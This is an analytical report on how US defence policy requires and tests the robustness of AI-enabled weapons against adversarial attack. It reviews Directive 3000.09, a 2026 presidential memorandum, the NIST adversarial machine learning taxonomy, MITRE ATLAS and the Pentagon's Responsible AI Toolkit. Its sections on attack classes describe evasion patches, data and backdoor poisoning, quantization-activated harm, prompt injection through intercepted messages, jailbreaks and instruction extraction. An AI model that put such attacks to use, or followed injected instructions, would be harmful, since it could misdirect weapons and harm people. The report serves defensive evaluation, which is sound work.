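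A service could face more scrutiny for fixing a weakness in a weapon than for leaving it alone. Suppose the senior officials approve a munition on the assumption that the enemy will use smoke and nets, and a year later the enemy starts printing adversarial patches. If the service modifies the munition to counter the patches, the new version may need another review. If it leaves the munition unchanged, the clause on modified versions does not clearly apply. The service would still have to monitor the enemy's change in tactics and consider more tests, but the senior officials might never reconsider their approval.

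How much this clause slows rapid reprogramming depends on the word "substantially," and the directive provides no test for deciding when retraining changes an algorithm substantially. Two rounds of senior approval could make a quick response impossible if every retraining counted, but a service could replace most of what a model had learned without another review if none did. The working group can advise whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

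### The waiver and the missing record

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 version named the three reviewers together as the officials who could request a waiver, and it did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

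The waiver also leaves the testing duties in place. A service in a hurry must still design for resilience against adversarial attacks and test whether the AI is robust, but it can avoid having to persuade three senior officials that the testing was good enough. This is a serious loss because the testing rules set no passing standard and depend heavily on someone who can reject weak evidence. The directive does not require a waiver to expire or the department to announce it.

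Outsiders have little evidence of how the review works in practice, including how strict it is or whether it takes place at all. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) reported that the department was still disclosing little about specific weapons and reviews.

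### Targeting software outside the weapon

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion the 2012 text did not contain. Software that searches drone video and recommends targets is covered when it is part of a weapon system, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to operators. The same software is probably not covered when it runs on a server at headquarters, although an enemy who fooled it there could misdirect many weapons that had each passed their own tests and were working correctly.

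*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security also suggests that the directive should cover AI outside the weapon, since AI in the war with Iran has automated or advised on steps before and after firing. NOTUS describes a mistaken US strike on an Iranian girls' school that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Nobody has shown that an enemy corrupted the data, and the report does not establish that AI selected the school. The case is still relevant because an enemy could try to plant a false record, which can send a working weapon to the wrong place.

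The exclusion is defensible if other rules cover the software. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, defended the older exclusion of cyber systems this way in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), saying that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement because other policies governed those systems. A directive built around approval before development and again before fielding would also be hard to apply to software that changes every week. These points justify putting the rules elsewhere, but not leaving targeting software without an adversarial test, so the dispute depends partly on whether another binding document requires one.

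### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The yearly schedule is new, but the original directive (Department of Defense, 2012) would have expired in November 2022 unless the department reissued it or certified it as current. A version amended in 2017 no longer contained that clause.

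The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", possibly including ones the designers did not intend. This goes further than a test against design requirements, but it is vaguer because it does not specify the level of performance or the circumstances. It also does not mention an adversary. A classifier that copes with snow, fog and a dirty lens performs under a variety of circumstances, even if an adversarial patch can fool it.

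Another passage does mention adversaries, but it sets a standard no program could meet. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. Taken literally, a smoke grenade that obscures a camera would breach this standard. The directive's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" at least gives testers a way to limit the problem.

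The memorandum's more useful provision for testers may be its order for standardized methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit the methods to two White House officials. The methods are for national security AI in general and will be published only "where appropriate", so weapons testers could receive detailed instructions that outsiders never see. The memorandum does not explain how these methods relate to the guidance on testing AI in weapons that Directive 3000.09 assigns to CDAO.

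Opinions differed on what the update might do. Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters designed it to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. His argument is plausible for faults that endanger the weapon's own users. It is less reassuring about attacks that nobody has tried in testing, because a commander cannot demand protection from an unknown weakness.

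The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. No published replacement had been found by 4 December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the replacement without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain further instructions.

The Pentagon has begun to reorganize how it buys and tests autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memo of 30 September that started work on an Autonomous Warfare Command and a new acquisition process with "rapid testing and fielding". On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further guidance from the project's leaders. A Senate bill proposes a similar command with authority over operational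 testing. Its testers could come to know autonomous weapons well, but they would work for an organization whose purpose is to get those weapons into use. NOTUS reports that other provisions in the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

A successor to the 2023 text may also have to be much shorter, because the department's current drafting rules limit most directives to 12 pages and the 2023 text fills 20 before its glossary. The drafters could cut the AI testing rules or move them to an instruction or manual, which would have room for the methods and measures that the directive lacks.

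## Classes of attack in the NIST taxonomy

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to withstand adversarial attacks but does not list any. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute, NIST, could fill this gap. It sorts attacks on AI into classes, gives the classes code numbers (evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022) and describes the known defenses.

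NIST first published the document, numbered NIST AI 100-2, in January 2024. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the 2025 edition added the coded index and sections on AI agents and on evaluating defenses. Most of the changes concerned generative AI. NIST planned to update the document every year, but the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was still current in November 2026.

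The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It excludes natural failures and leaves conventional break-ins to cybersecurity catalogues. For example, it does not cover an intruder changing the threshold at which a drone reports a target, even though the drone may then miss as many tanks as it would under an attack the taxonomy does cover.

### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

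Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five properties:

- The type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, as a vehicle classifier does. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images.
- The stage of the life cycle, which is either training or deployment.
- The attacker's goal. An availability breakdown makes the system unusable or slow, an integrity violation makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. Generative systems have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the outputs.
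- The attacker's capabilities. Against predictive AI, these include control of training data, of the model's parameters, of its source code or of the inputs it receives in use. An attacker may also have query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the answers. Some attackers can alter training images but not their labels.
- The attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

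These properties make up most of a threat model. A program could specify, for instance, that its classifier must withstand white-box evasion by an enemy who can repaint vehicles but cannot tamper with the training data. This is far more precise than requiring resistance to "adversarial attacks", but it still does not specify how long the red team may search or how many failures are acceptable.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. This makes sense for an online service that answers anyone's queries, but an enemy can't send images to a drone in flight and read its outputs. The enemy may, however, recover a crashed drone and copy its model. White-box testing, which the taxonomy presents mainly as a check against the worst case, may therefore represent a realistic enemy. NIST's definition of a white-box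 attack also includes adaptive attacks.

### Attacks on a drone that recognizes vehicles

A hypothetical armed drone has a classifier that labels vehicles as tanks, trucks or ambulances, using a visible-light camera and an infrared camera. An operator approves each target. The contractor started with a public image model, trained it further on military images and compressed it to fit the drone's small computer. Developers retrain the model on images from completed missions.

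The table applies NIST's classes of attack on predictive AI to this drone. NIST's life cycle has no military test stages, so the last column is an inference from how each attack works.

| Class | What it would look like | Who could mount it | Where testers could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A pattern on a tank hides it or makes it look like a truck | Troops with paint or netting, more effectively if they have a copy of the model | Developmental testing with full access to the model; operational testing shows the effect in the field |
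| Availability poisoning | Corrupted training images make the classifier worse at everything | A data supplier, or an intruder in the data store | Developmental testing, through ordinary accuracy checks |
| Targeted poisoning | The classifier fails on one chosen type of vehicle | The same people | Developmental testing, if enough test images show that vehicle |
| Backdoor poisoning | The classifier works normally until a vehicle carries a certain mark | Someone who can corrupt the training and later place the mark | Developmental testing, by inspecting the data and model; operational testing would probably miss it |
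| Model poisoning | The public model already contains hidden faults | The model's supplier, or an insider | Supply-chain checks and developmental testing |
| Energy-latency attack | Certain inputs slow the computer and drain the battery | Someone who can feed inputs to the model | Developmental testing on the drone's own computer |
| Model extraction | The enemy builds a working copy of the classifier | Someone who can run many images through a captured drone | Developmental testing and cyber testing |
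| Attacks on data privacy | The enemy learns what the training images contained | Someone with the model or its answers | Developmental testing |

Evasion needs the least access of any class of attack. The attacker usually uses optimization to find the smallest or least conspicuous change that produces the wrong label. A physical pattern must also keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so a red team that tested patches only from directly overhead could misjudge which ones work at a slant. One technique, expectation over transformation, optimizes the pattern for many simulated views at once. Models that locate objects as well as naming them are harder to fool, because the pattern has to work at different scales and in several overlapping regions of the image.

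An enemy without a copy of the drone's model could design a pattern against the public model that the contractor started with, because attacks often transfer between models. An enemy that captured a drone but could not copy its software could still query the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take under 17 minutes at one query a second. That figure comes from attackers who could set each pixel directly, so a printed pattern that has to work outdoors would probably take longer.

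Targeted poisoning can have little effect on a model's overall accuracy. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test images show a new type of air-defense vehicle. A poisoned classifier that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. To detect the problem, testers would have to report results for each type of vehicle, and even then 20 images is a small sample.

A backdoor attack requires more of the attacker, who typically has to control both the training data and what the camera later sees. An operational test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the soldiers playing the enemy would not know which mark to paint on their vehicles to trigger it.

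Retraining gives an enemy a way to poison the data without breaking into a system. In the real incidents Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers exploited a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-detection service, all of which kept learning from new inputs. The drone's developers label the mission images themselves, but the enemy decides which vehicles appear in them and how those vehicles look. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning, because the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. It is a particular concern for the rapid reprogramming that Directive 3000.09 requires.

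Compression can introduce weaknesses too. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, and the resulting errors can make the model easier to attack. Researchers have also built language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful once quantized. Red teams should therefore attack the version deployed on the weapon, even if the full-precision version is easier to run in a laboratory.

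Privacy attacks matter for AI-enabled weapons mainly because they help an attacker mount other attacks, such as using an extracted model for white-box evasion. Differential privacy, the best-established protection for training data, limits what anyone can learn about a single training record, but it does not prevent model extraction.

### When the weapon includes a generative model

Suppose a later version of the drone has a language model that reads intelligence reports and intercepted messages, then suggests where to search. The vehicle classifier faces the same attacks as before, and the language model exposes the drone to several more.

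In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an enemy who expects its radio messages to be intercepted could send one containing text that directs a drone's search away from a certain valley. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably separate them. Anyone who can get text into the model's sources could attempt it without touching the drone.

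Direct prompting attacks come from the system's user, who might be a careless operator or an enemy with a captured control station. A jailbreak is a direct attack that gets around the owner's restrictions, such as a rule against suggesting searches near hospitals. NIST classes jailbreaks as misuse. Direct prompts can also extract the model's hidden instructions or the reports it has been given.

Attackers can also poison generative models. Developers often collect training data for these models from public websites, and an attacker can buy an expired web address on a data supplier's list and replace the content there. Some backdoors survive later safety training.

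The danger is greater if the language model is part of an agent, a program that acts on the model's output. A false suggestion wastes an operator's time, but an agent can carry out the attacker's plan by itself, for example by sending the drone to the wrong valley. Testers can look for prompt injection during developmental testing, but they would need to repeat the tests whenever the system gains a new source of text or a new ability to act.

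### The limits of defenses and of testing them

Vassilev and colleagues identify three promising defenses against evasion. Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer, which can guarantee that small changes will not alter the label. Formal verification proves that the model behaves correctly within stated limits, but it requires a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks.

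A correct guarantee from randomized smoothing could still provide little assurance about a painted vehicle. The guarantee usually covers changes only up to a certain overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the guarantee covers changes up to size 0.5. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts each pixel by 0.5 has a size of 25, which is 50 times the limit. A contractor who advertised "certified robustness" would need to explain which changes the certificate covers.

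These defenses also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose classifier A identifies 95% of ordinary vehicles and 40% of patched ones, while classifier B identifies 90% and 70%. Classifier A identifies more vehicles overall only if fewer than one in seven carries a patch. Choosing between them therefore requires predicting how often the enemy will use patches, and an enemy who discovered A's weakness would have good reason to use more.

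Research cited by Vassilev and colleagues shows that detecting adversarial examples is, in general, as hard as classifying them correctly, which weakens the case for relying on a monitor to warn the operator of manipulated images. Many methods for detecting backdoors assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Theorists have also described backdoors that no test could detect, although nobody has shown that these are practical.

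Vassilev and colleagues write that research results on defenses are routinely impossible to compare, because teams use different assumptions and methods, and that stronger attacks have defeated many published defenses. They recommend that whoever proposes a defense also try to break it with adaptive attacks. This is sound advice for a contractor, but a contractor has less reason than an independent red team to keep trying after the first few attacks fail.

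The document still supports adversarial testing before deployment because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest harder to carry out. It also warns that organizations may need other protections. For the drone, this could mean continuing to require the operator's approval or forbidding its use near ambulances.

### Voluntary terms for every sector

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, wrote the taxonomy for anyone who designs, deploys or evaluates AI in any sector. By its own description, the document is voluntary guidance without "the force or effect of law". It contains no test procedures for weapons. It also recommends no level of acceptable risk, because that depends on the use, so testers cannot take a pass mark from it.

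Judged by the five questions above, the taxonomy names the threat well and offers some help with methods, but it binds nobody and attaches no consequence to failure. If a contract or defense instruction cited it, the effect would depend on the wording. "See NIST AI 100-2 for definitions" would add only a vocabulary, while "The red team must attempt every applicable class in NIST AI 100-2" would create a duty that an auditor could check. Someone would still have to decide which classes apply and how hard the team must try.

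### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, a non-profit organization that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of methods for breaking into computer networks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) explains that ATLAS arranges attacks by tactics (the attacker's immediate goals) and techniques (ways to achieve them). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recommends it to analysts who want to anticipate how attackers will operate.

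*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) lists the ATLAS tactics in roughly the order an attacker might use them, starting with reconnaissance, resource development and initial access. An enemy trying to fool the drone might read about its cameras in a trade magazine, obtain a similar model, test patterns on it and then paint one on a tank. NIST would call the result an evasion attack. ATLAS also records the preparation, which shows defenders where they could have interfered, for example by publishing less about the cameras.

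NIST and ATLAS use "evasion" differently, which matters when comparing reports. In NIST's taxonomy, it means fooling any trained model through its inputs, whereas the ATLAS tactic "defense evasion" means getting past security software that uses machine learning. NIST also has a class for property inference, which reveals general facts about the training data, such as what share of the images show desert, but *Securing AI Systems* found no ATLAS entry for it.

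*ATLAS-AL* (2026) describes an auditing method that happens to share the catalogue's name. The researchers searched for inputs that made image classifiers give a chosen wrong answer, and found them even for classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. They labelled the work with the catalogue's codes AML.T0043 (crafting adversarial data) and AML.T0015 (evading a model). These codes identify the kind of attack, but another team would also need the number of queries, the pairs of classes and the experimental settings to repeat the audit.

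*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining the catalogues, using ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for the steps around it, such as stealing a password. The combination would suit a test in which an intruder enters the contractor's network and corrupts the drone's training images. It adds less to a test of paint and netting, where the enemy may never enter a network.

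### Decoys and combined attacks

Physical decoys are hard to classify in either catalogue. An inflatable tank can fool the drone without exploiting a weakness specific to machine learning, so it seems to fall outside NIST's scope. But Vassilev and colleagues count people who wore masks and wigs to fool a face recognition service among their real cases of evasion, and an inflatable tank is not very different. A program could claim to have covered evasion by testing only mathematically optimized patches, without ever testing the drone against a decoy.

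Evidence from real attackers gives red teams good reason to try simple attacks as well as those that use optimization. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, not optimization. An army with a research laboratory may behave differently from criminals trying to evade a web filter.

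Classifying attacks on the model also leaves out their effect on the mission. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that much work on adversarial machine learning focuses on the model or its development pipeline and does not always establish whether an attacker has compromised the larger system. For example, an operator who would normally notice a mislabelled ambulance could approve a strike on it if smoke has also blurred the picture.

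Adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining several kinds of data are not necessarily more robust when an attacker manipulates only one kind, and that researchers have built attacks that manipulate several kinds at once. Their discussion concerns models in general, and the taxonomy has no separate class for attacks in which an enemy physically degrades one sensor and deceives the model through another.

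Testing two measures separately can leave a wide range of possible results for an attack that combines them. Suppose a drone reports a tank if either its visible-light camera or its infrared camera detects it. In separate tests, a painted pattern defeats the visible-light camera 60% of the time, and a heat-blocking cover defeats the infrared camera 50% of the time. If the failures were independent, the drone would miss 30% of tanks that used both. But the same conditions, such as long range, may help both measures work, or each may work best when the other does not. Even if neither measure changes how well the other works, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. To narrow that range, testers have to put the pattern and the cover on the same tank.

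## Robust AI in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Pathway and Toolkit

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 takes its definition of "robust AI" from the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, not from NIST's taxonomy. The Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the Pathway in June 2022. Responsible AI, or RAI, is the department's name for its effort to apply the five ethical principles it adopted in 2020 to all its AI, in combat and outside it.

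In the directive, the term includes withstanding adversarial attacks and spoofing. The Pathway set out 64 lines of effort to help the department follow its principles, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. CDAO calls the RAI Toolkit the Pathway's cornerstone and announced it as a "key deliverable" on 14 November 2023 in *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). The announcement shows that the department finished the Toolkit, but not that it completed the Pathway's other work on testing and security.

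In its July 2022 information sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation*, CDAO warned programs that there would be no "magic 'RAI' numbers" to set requirements against. Programs would instead build an assurance case, an argument from several kinds of evidence that they had reduced their risks. The warning makes sense for RAI as a whole, since no number could express whether a weapon is ethical. It is less convincing for adversarial robustness, because testers can count how many vehicles with adversarial patches a classifier misses. In the same sheet, CDAO also wanted programs to treat RAI just like performance, reliability and safety requirements, which are often numerical.

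### What the Toolkit contains

The Toolkit is a voluntary set of questions, tools and document templates for teams that build or buy AI. Its core is the SHIELD assessment, named after six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. "Operationalization" here means turning a broad principle into something a team can do or measure.

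During the assessment, the team writes statements of concern, short factual descriptions of risks. For the vehicle-recognizing drone, one might read, "The classifier may miss a tank that carries an adversarial patch." Developers use these statements to plan remedies and revisit them as the product changes. A chart of roles shows who should answer each question, so a program manager who knows nothing about attacking models can pass questions on that subject to someone who does.

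The assessment also directs users to a list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. CDAO describes the list as illustrative and does not endorse the outside tools, which must still go through the normal approval process. A version for generative AI, released in December 2024, kept much of the original content and added 33 tools, according to CDAO.

### Answering the questions on attack

In the testing step, CDAO has teams consider whether they tested every part of the system, including the sensor, data, model and environment. Teams also consider whether they tested components both separately and together and, for a swarm, whether they tested the devices in cooperation. Four questions about robustness follow. The answers below are invented, but a program developing the drone could truthfully give any of them.

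| Tested for robustness against | What a "yes" could mean | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and adversarial perturbations | Testers added random noise to images and ran one published attack | Whether a stronger attack would work |
| Adversarial attack | Testers put a patch from an old research paper on a truck | Whether a patch designed for this classifier would hide the truck |
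| Drift in the data, concept or model, "or data poisoning" | Testers tried the classifier on winter images | Whether anyone had poisoned the training data |
| Human error and unintended or malicious use | Testers checked what happens if an operator approves the wrong target | What an enemy could do with a captured control station |

The question about drift is particularly easy to satisfy because it covers both a natural failure and a deliberate attack. A team that had never looked for poisoning could answer yes because of its winter images. The next group of questions is better written because it starts with "how", so a team has to describe its testing for security, safety and four other qualities, not just confirm it.

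CDAO says teams should use red-teaming or bounties (rewards for people who find faults) "if applicable", but it does not define when red-teaming applies. A program could decide that red-teaming does not apply to a drone with a human operator, even though an operator cannot correct a classifier that never flags a hidden tank.

Threat modelling comes up only in the following step, on documentation and security. A team that followed the steps in order would test its system before deciding which enemy to test it against. A sensible team would write the threat model first, which the Toolkit allows because users can adapt the process.

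A team could answer no to all four robustness questions, record the gaps as statements of concern and continue with the program. The only question in this part of the assessment that can stop a program is whether the team has the security and cybersecurity approvals it needs to proceed. Officials grant those approvals outside the Toolkit, and they could approve a drone with a well-protected network even if painting a tank would fool its classifier.

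### Putting a score on an enemy

CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*, the companion to SHIELD, is a voluntary method for scoring risks. Assessors classify risks as social, technological, operational, political, economic or sustainability risks. They judge how likely each event is and how bad its consequences would be, then read a score from a matrix. After choosing a remedy, they score the risk again and add up the scores in each group.

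In the guide's example, a risk with extreme consequences scores 12 if it is likely and 4 if it is very unlikely. A patch that makes an ambulance look like a tank could have extreme consequences, so the same drone could score 4 or 12 for this risk, depending on how likely assessors think the enemy is to use the patch. The "very unlikely" band runs from zero to about 20%, so an attack expected in one engagement out of five can get the same score as one expected almost never. Such estimates suit equipment failures better than attacks, because an enemy chooses how often to use the patch.

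Decision makers set their own limits. In one example in the guide, a system is acceptable if every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of human or environmental harm, and each group of risks totals less than 30. No weapon could literally meet the condition on harm. The limit on totals can also penalize thoroughness. If a team lists the eight classes of attack on the drone separately under technological risks and scores each one 4, the total is 32 and the system fails. If the team instead enters "adversarial attack" as a single risk with a score of 4, the system passes that limit.

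The guide also covers AI systems that depend on one another, such as a language model that suggests where the drone should search. Assessors estimate the strength of the dependency as a percentage and add that share of the supporting system's score to the dependent system's score. At 30%, a score of 7 for the language model adds 2.1 to the drone's. With this method, assessors at least consider that an attack can arrive through another system, but the percentage is a judgment and does not describe what a planted message would make the drone do.

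Assessors are supposed to reduce risks to data first, then turn to infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally the operation of the model. This order suits poisoning, which often begins in the data. It helps less with evasion, because an adversarial patch can fool even a classifier trained on clean images.

If a system misses its limits, its fielding "should be escalated appropriately". The guide does not specify which official should receive the case or what that official must do. CDAO states that the questions are not "go/no-go criteria".

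### Robustness, reliability, resilience and security

One drone can do well on some of these qualities and badly on others. Suppose it identifies 95% of vehicles in the conditions its specification describes. This measures its reliability, which the White House memorandum of June 2026 defines as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. If the figure drops to 60% when the enemy uses a patch, the drone is not very robust against that attack. If developers get it back to 90% within 15 days, they have shown resilience in the usual engineering sense of recovering from harm. The drone is secure if an intruder cannot steal, alter or disable its model, but a patch can still fool a secure drone.

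The Pentagon's documents do not distinguish between these meanings. The Toolkit's testing step is titled "Robustness, Resilience, and Reliability" but, of the three, has specific questions only about robustness. Those questions cover poisoning and malicious use, which security staff would normally try to prevent. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to design for *resilience* against adversarial attacks and then test whether the AI is *robust*. The risk guide, which follows another NIST publication, the AI Risk Management Framework, lists "secure and resilient" and "valid and reliable" as desirable qualities but has no separate entry for robustness.

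The White House memorandum's definition of robustness does not mention an enemy. The memorandum puts adversarial attacks under "AI incident response", among the things agencies must prepare for, detect and recover from. An official who relied on these definitions could leave attacks to the people who handle incidents.

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommended that the Defense Department adopt NIST's terms and definitions for several qualities, including robustness. Shared definitions would make reports from different offices easier to compare, but each report would still have to name the attacks that testers had tried.

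### A usable method or a questionnaire

In its 2022 sheet, CDAO explained that it wanted the Toolkit to help ordinary staff draft sound test plans for experts to review, because people who understand AI, ethics and testing were in short supply. The question about adversarial attack gives a program manager a more specific task than the principle that AI should be reliable, even if the first step is only to find someone who can answer it. The written record also helps later reviewers by showing them what hasn't been tested, such as whether anyone has tried adversarial patches on the classifier.

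This is a good argument for the Toolkit, but it depends on the team wanting to find problems. No rule stops a manager who is behind schedule from skipping the assessment, answering the questions with weak tests or setting generous limits. Honest teams may even look worse, because they give critics a longer list of concerns to use against them. The argument would be more persuasive if CDAO could show that teams using the Toolkit found and fixed more weaknesses than similar teams without it.

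Critics could fairly object that the robustness questions have no consequences. That objection is weaker against the Toolkit itself, which CDAO offers as voluntary help, than against any policy that treats a completed assessment as proof of adversarial testing. The Toolkit's developers planned to add standard contract language, which could have made some of the questions enforceable. For example, a contract could require the supplier to use a copy of the model to attack the delivered classifier and report how many vehicles the classifier missed. If the contract required only a completed SHIELD assessment, the supplier could still use the old patch.

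### After the January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) gave "Responsible AI" a different emphasis in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. In the passage on the subject, the department rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, but does not discuss reliability or attack. The Secretary also ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, but did not name or withdraw the Pathway or the Toolkit.

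The strategy's treatment of testing matters more for adversarial robustness. It lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees standards for developmental testing, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Programs don't need a waiver to ignore the Toolkit, but the board's power, read literally, could extend to testing duties that exist only in department policy, including some in Directive 3000.09.

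CDAO also has to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. This would affect the drone's language model more than its vehicle classifier. A red team would have to finish testing within those 30 days or continue after deployment, and each new model could make earlier findings outdated. The strategy requires measuring deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but its unclassified text does not require measuring performance under attack.

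Other parts of the strategy could help. The Swarm Forge project is meant to bring elite military units and technology developers together to test ways of fighting "with and against" AI-enabled capabilities. Troops who regularly try to defeat AI could make a very good red team if their findings reach the developers of American weapons. The strategy also aims to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which is the right goal for a classifier facing new adversarial patches, but those updates still need to be tested.

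CDAO was adapting the Toolkit to a faster pace before the strategy appeared. In September 2025, Johnson (2025), then the department's Chief of Responsible AI, presented a "Rapid Deployment" version that displays only the most essential questions. Its value for adversarial testing depends on whether it includes the questions about attack.

The Toolkit seems to have survived under a new name. By August 2026 the department was offering CDAO's *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, a "self-evaluation resource" based on the same ethical principles, and its logo file was still called "rai-toolkit-logo". A CDAO list of documents from June 2026 still included the generative-AI version. These pages show that the Toolkit was available to teams, but they don't show whether weapons programs used it.

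The renamed Toolkit runs in environments known as IL2 and IL5, which the department uses for unclassified information. A weapons program is likely to classify the details of an adversarial patch that defeats its drone, so it would have to record its most important test results outside the Toolkit.

The Pathway's status is less clear. The White House memorandum rescinded an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", but the Pathway predates the 2024 memorandum by more than two years. The White House also ordered the department to update all relevant policies and then review them every year, which could lead the department to revise the Pathway or drop it without an announcement. The Pathway's definition of robust AI still matters for weapons as long as the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 is in force, and no replacement has been published. The directive's order to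 turn the Responsible AI strategy into testable requirements would lose much of its meaning if the department abandoned the Pathway.

A recent rule on software shows how the department can make its advice binding. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. For proprietary software, developers may use only AI services that meet the requirements in the department's AI cybersecurity guide and have been authorized through its approval process. An instruction on weapons could cite the Toolkit's questions about attack in the same way. Programs would then have to answer them, and someone with the power to reject weak answers would have to read them.

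## Adversarial testing in Pentagon guidebooks for AI-enabled systems

A program manager who cannot answer the RAI Toolkit's questions about attack can pass them to a tester. Two offices have issued guidance for testers. In 2024, CDAO published four frameworks for planning AI tests. The office that oversees developmental testing, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that September.

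All of these guidebooks are advisory. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is binding, but it covers operational and live-fire testing. The guidebooks cover the earlier stage, when developers can still change the model easily.

### CDAO's four frameworks

CDAO (2024) announced the frameworks on 20 May 2024 as a first step, with guidebooks and "codebooks" to follow. The frameworks apply to AI across the department, not to weapons in particular, and the announcement does not mention an enemy. An earlier briefing, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), describes operational testing as representative missions "against realistic adversaries". Neither this phrase nor "adaptive adversaries" in Directive 3000.09 requires anyone to attack the model itself.

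The Department of Defense's AI guidebook summarizes all four frameworks. The table shows what its summary contains on attack.

| Framework | Attacks named | Methods | Measures | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Adversarial threats", with no types given | Red teaming "or other adversarial testing" | Correctness; also robustness and resilience, without a formula | Before the model joins the system |
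| Systems integration | Poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks | A system threat model, test cases, automated searches for weaknesses | Whether the system meets its security requirements | During integration, and again after retraining |
| Human-systems integration | None | Trials with representative users, heavy workloads and free play | Workload, usability, and whether users' trust matches performance | From early design into service |
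| Operational | Extraction and poisoning | Adversarial examples, robustness training, realistic missions | Metrics that testers "should" develop | From development into service |

The framework on systems integration comes closest to an adversarial test plan. CDAO recommends that testers use a threat model to identify possible attacks and the failures they could cause, then write test cases. The test office cautions in its summary that the expertise and cost of developing threat models are "usually considerable". It does not include a sample that a small program could adapt.

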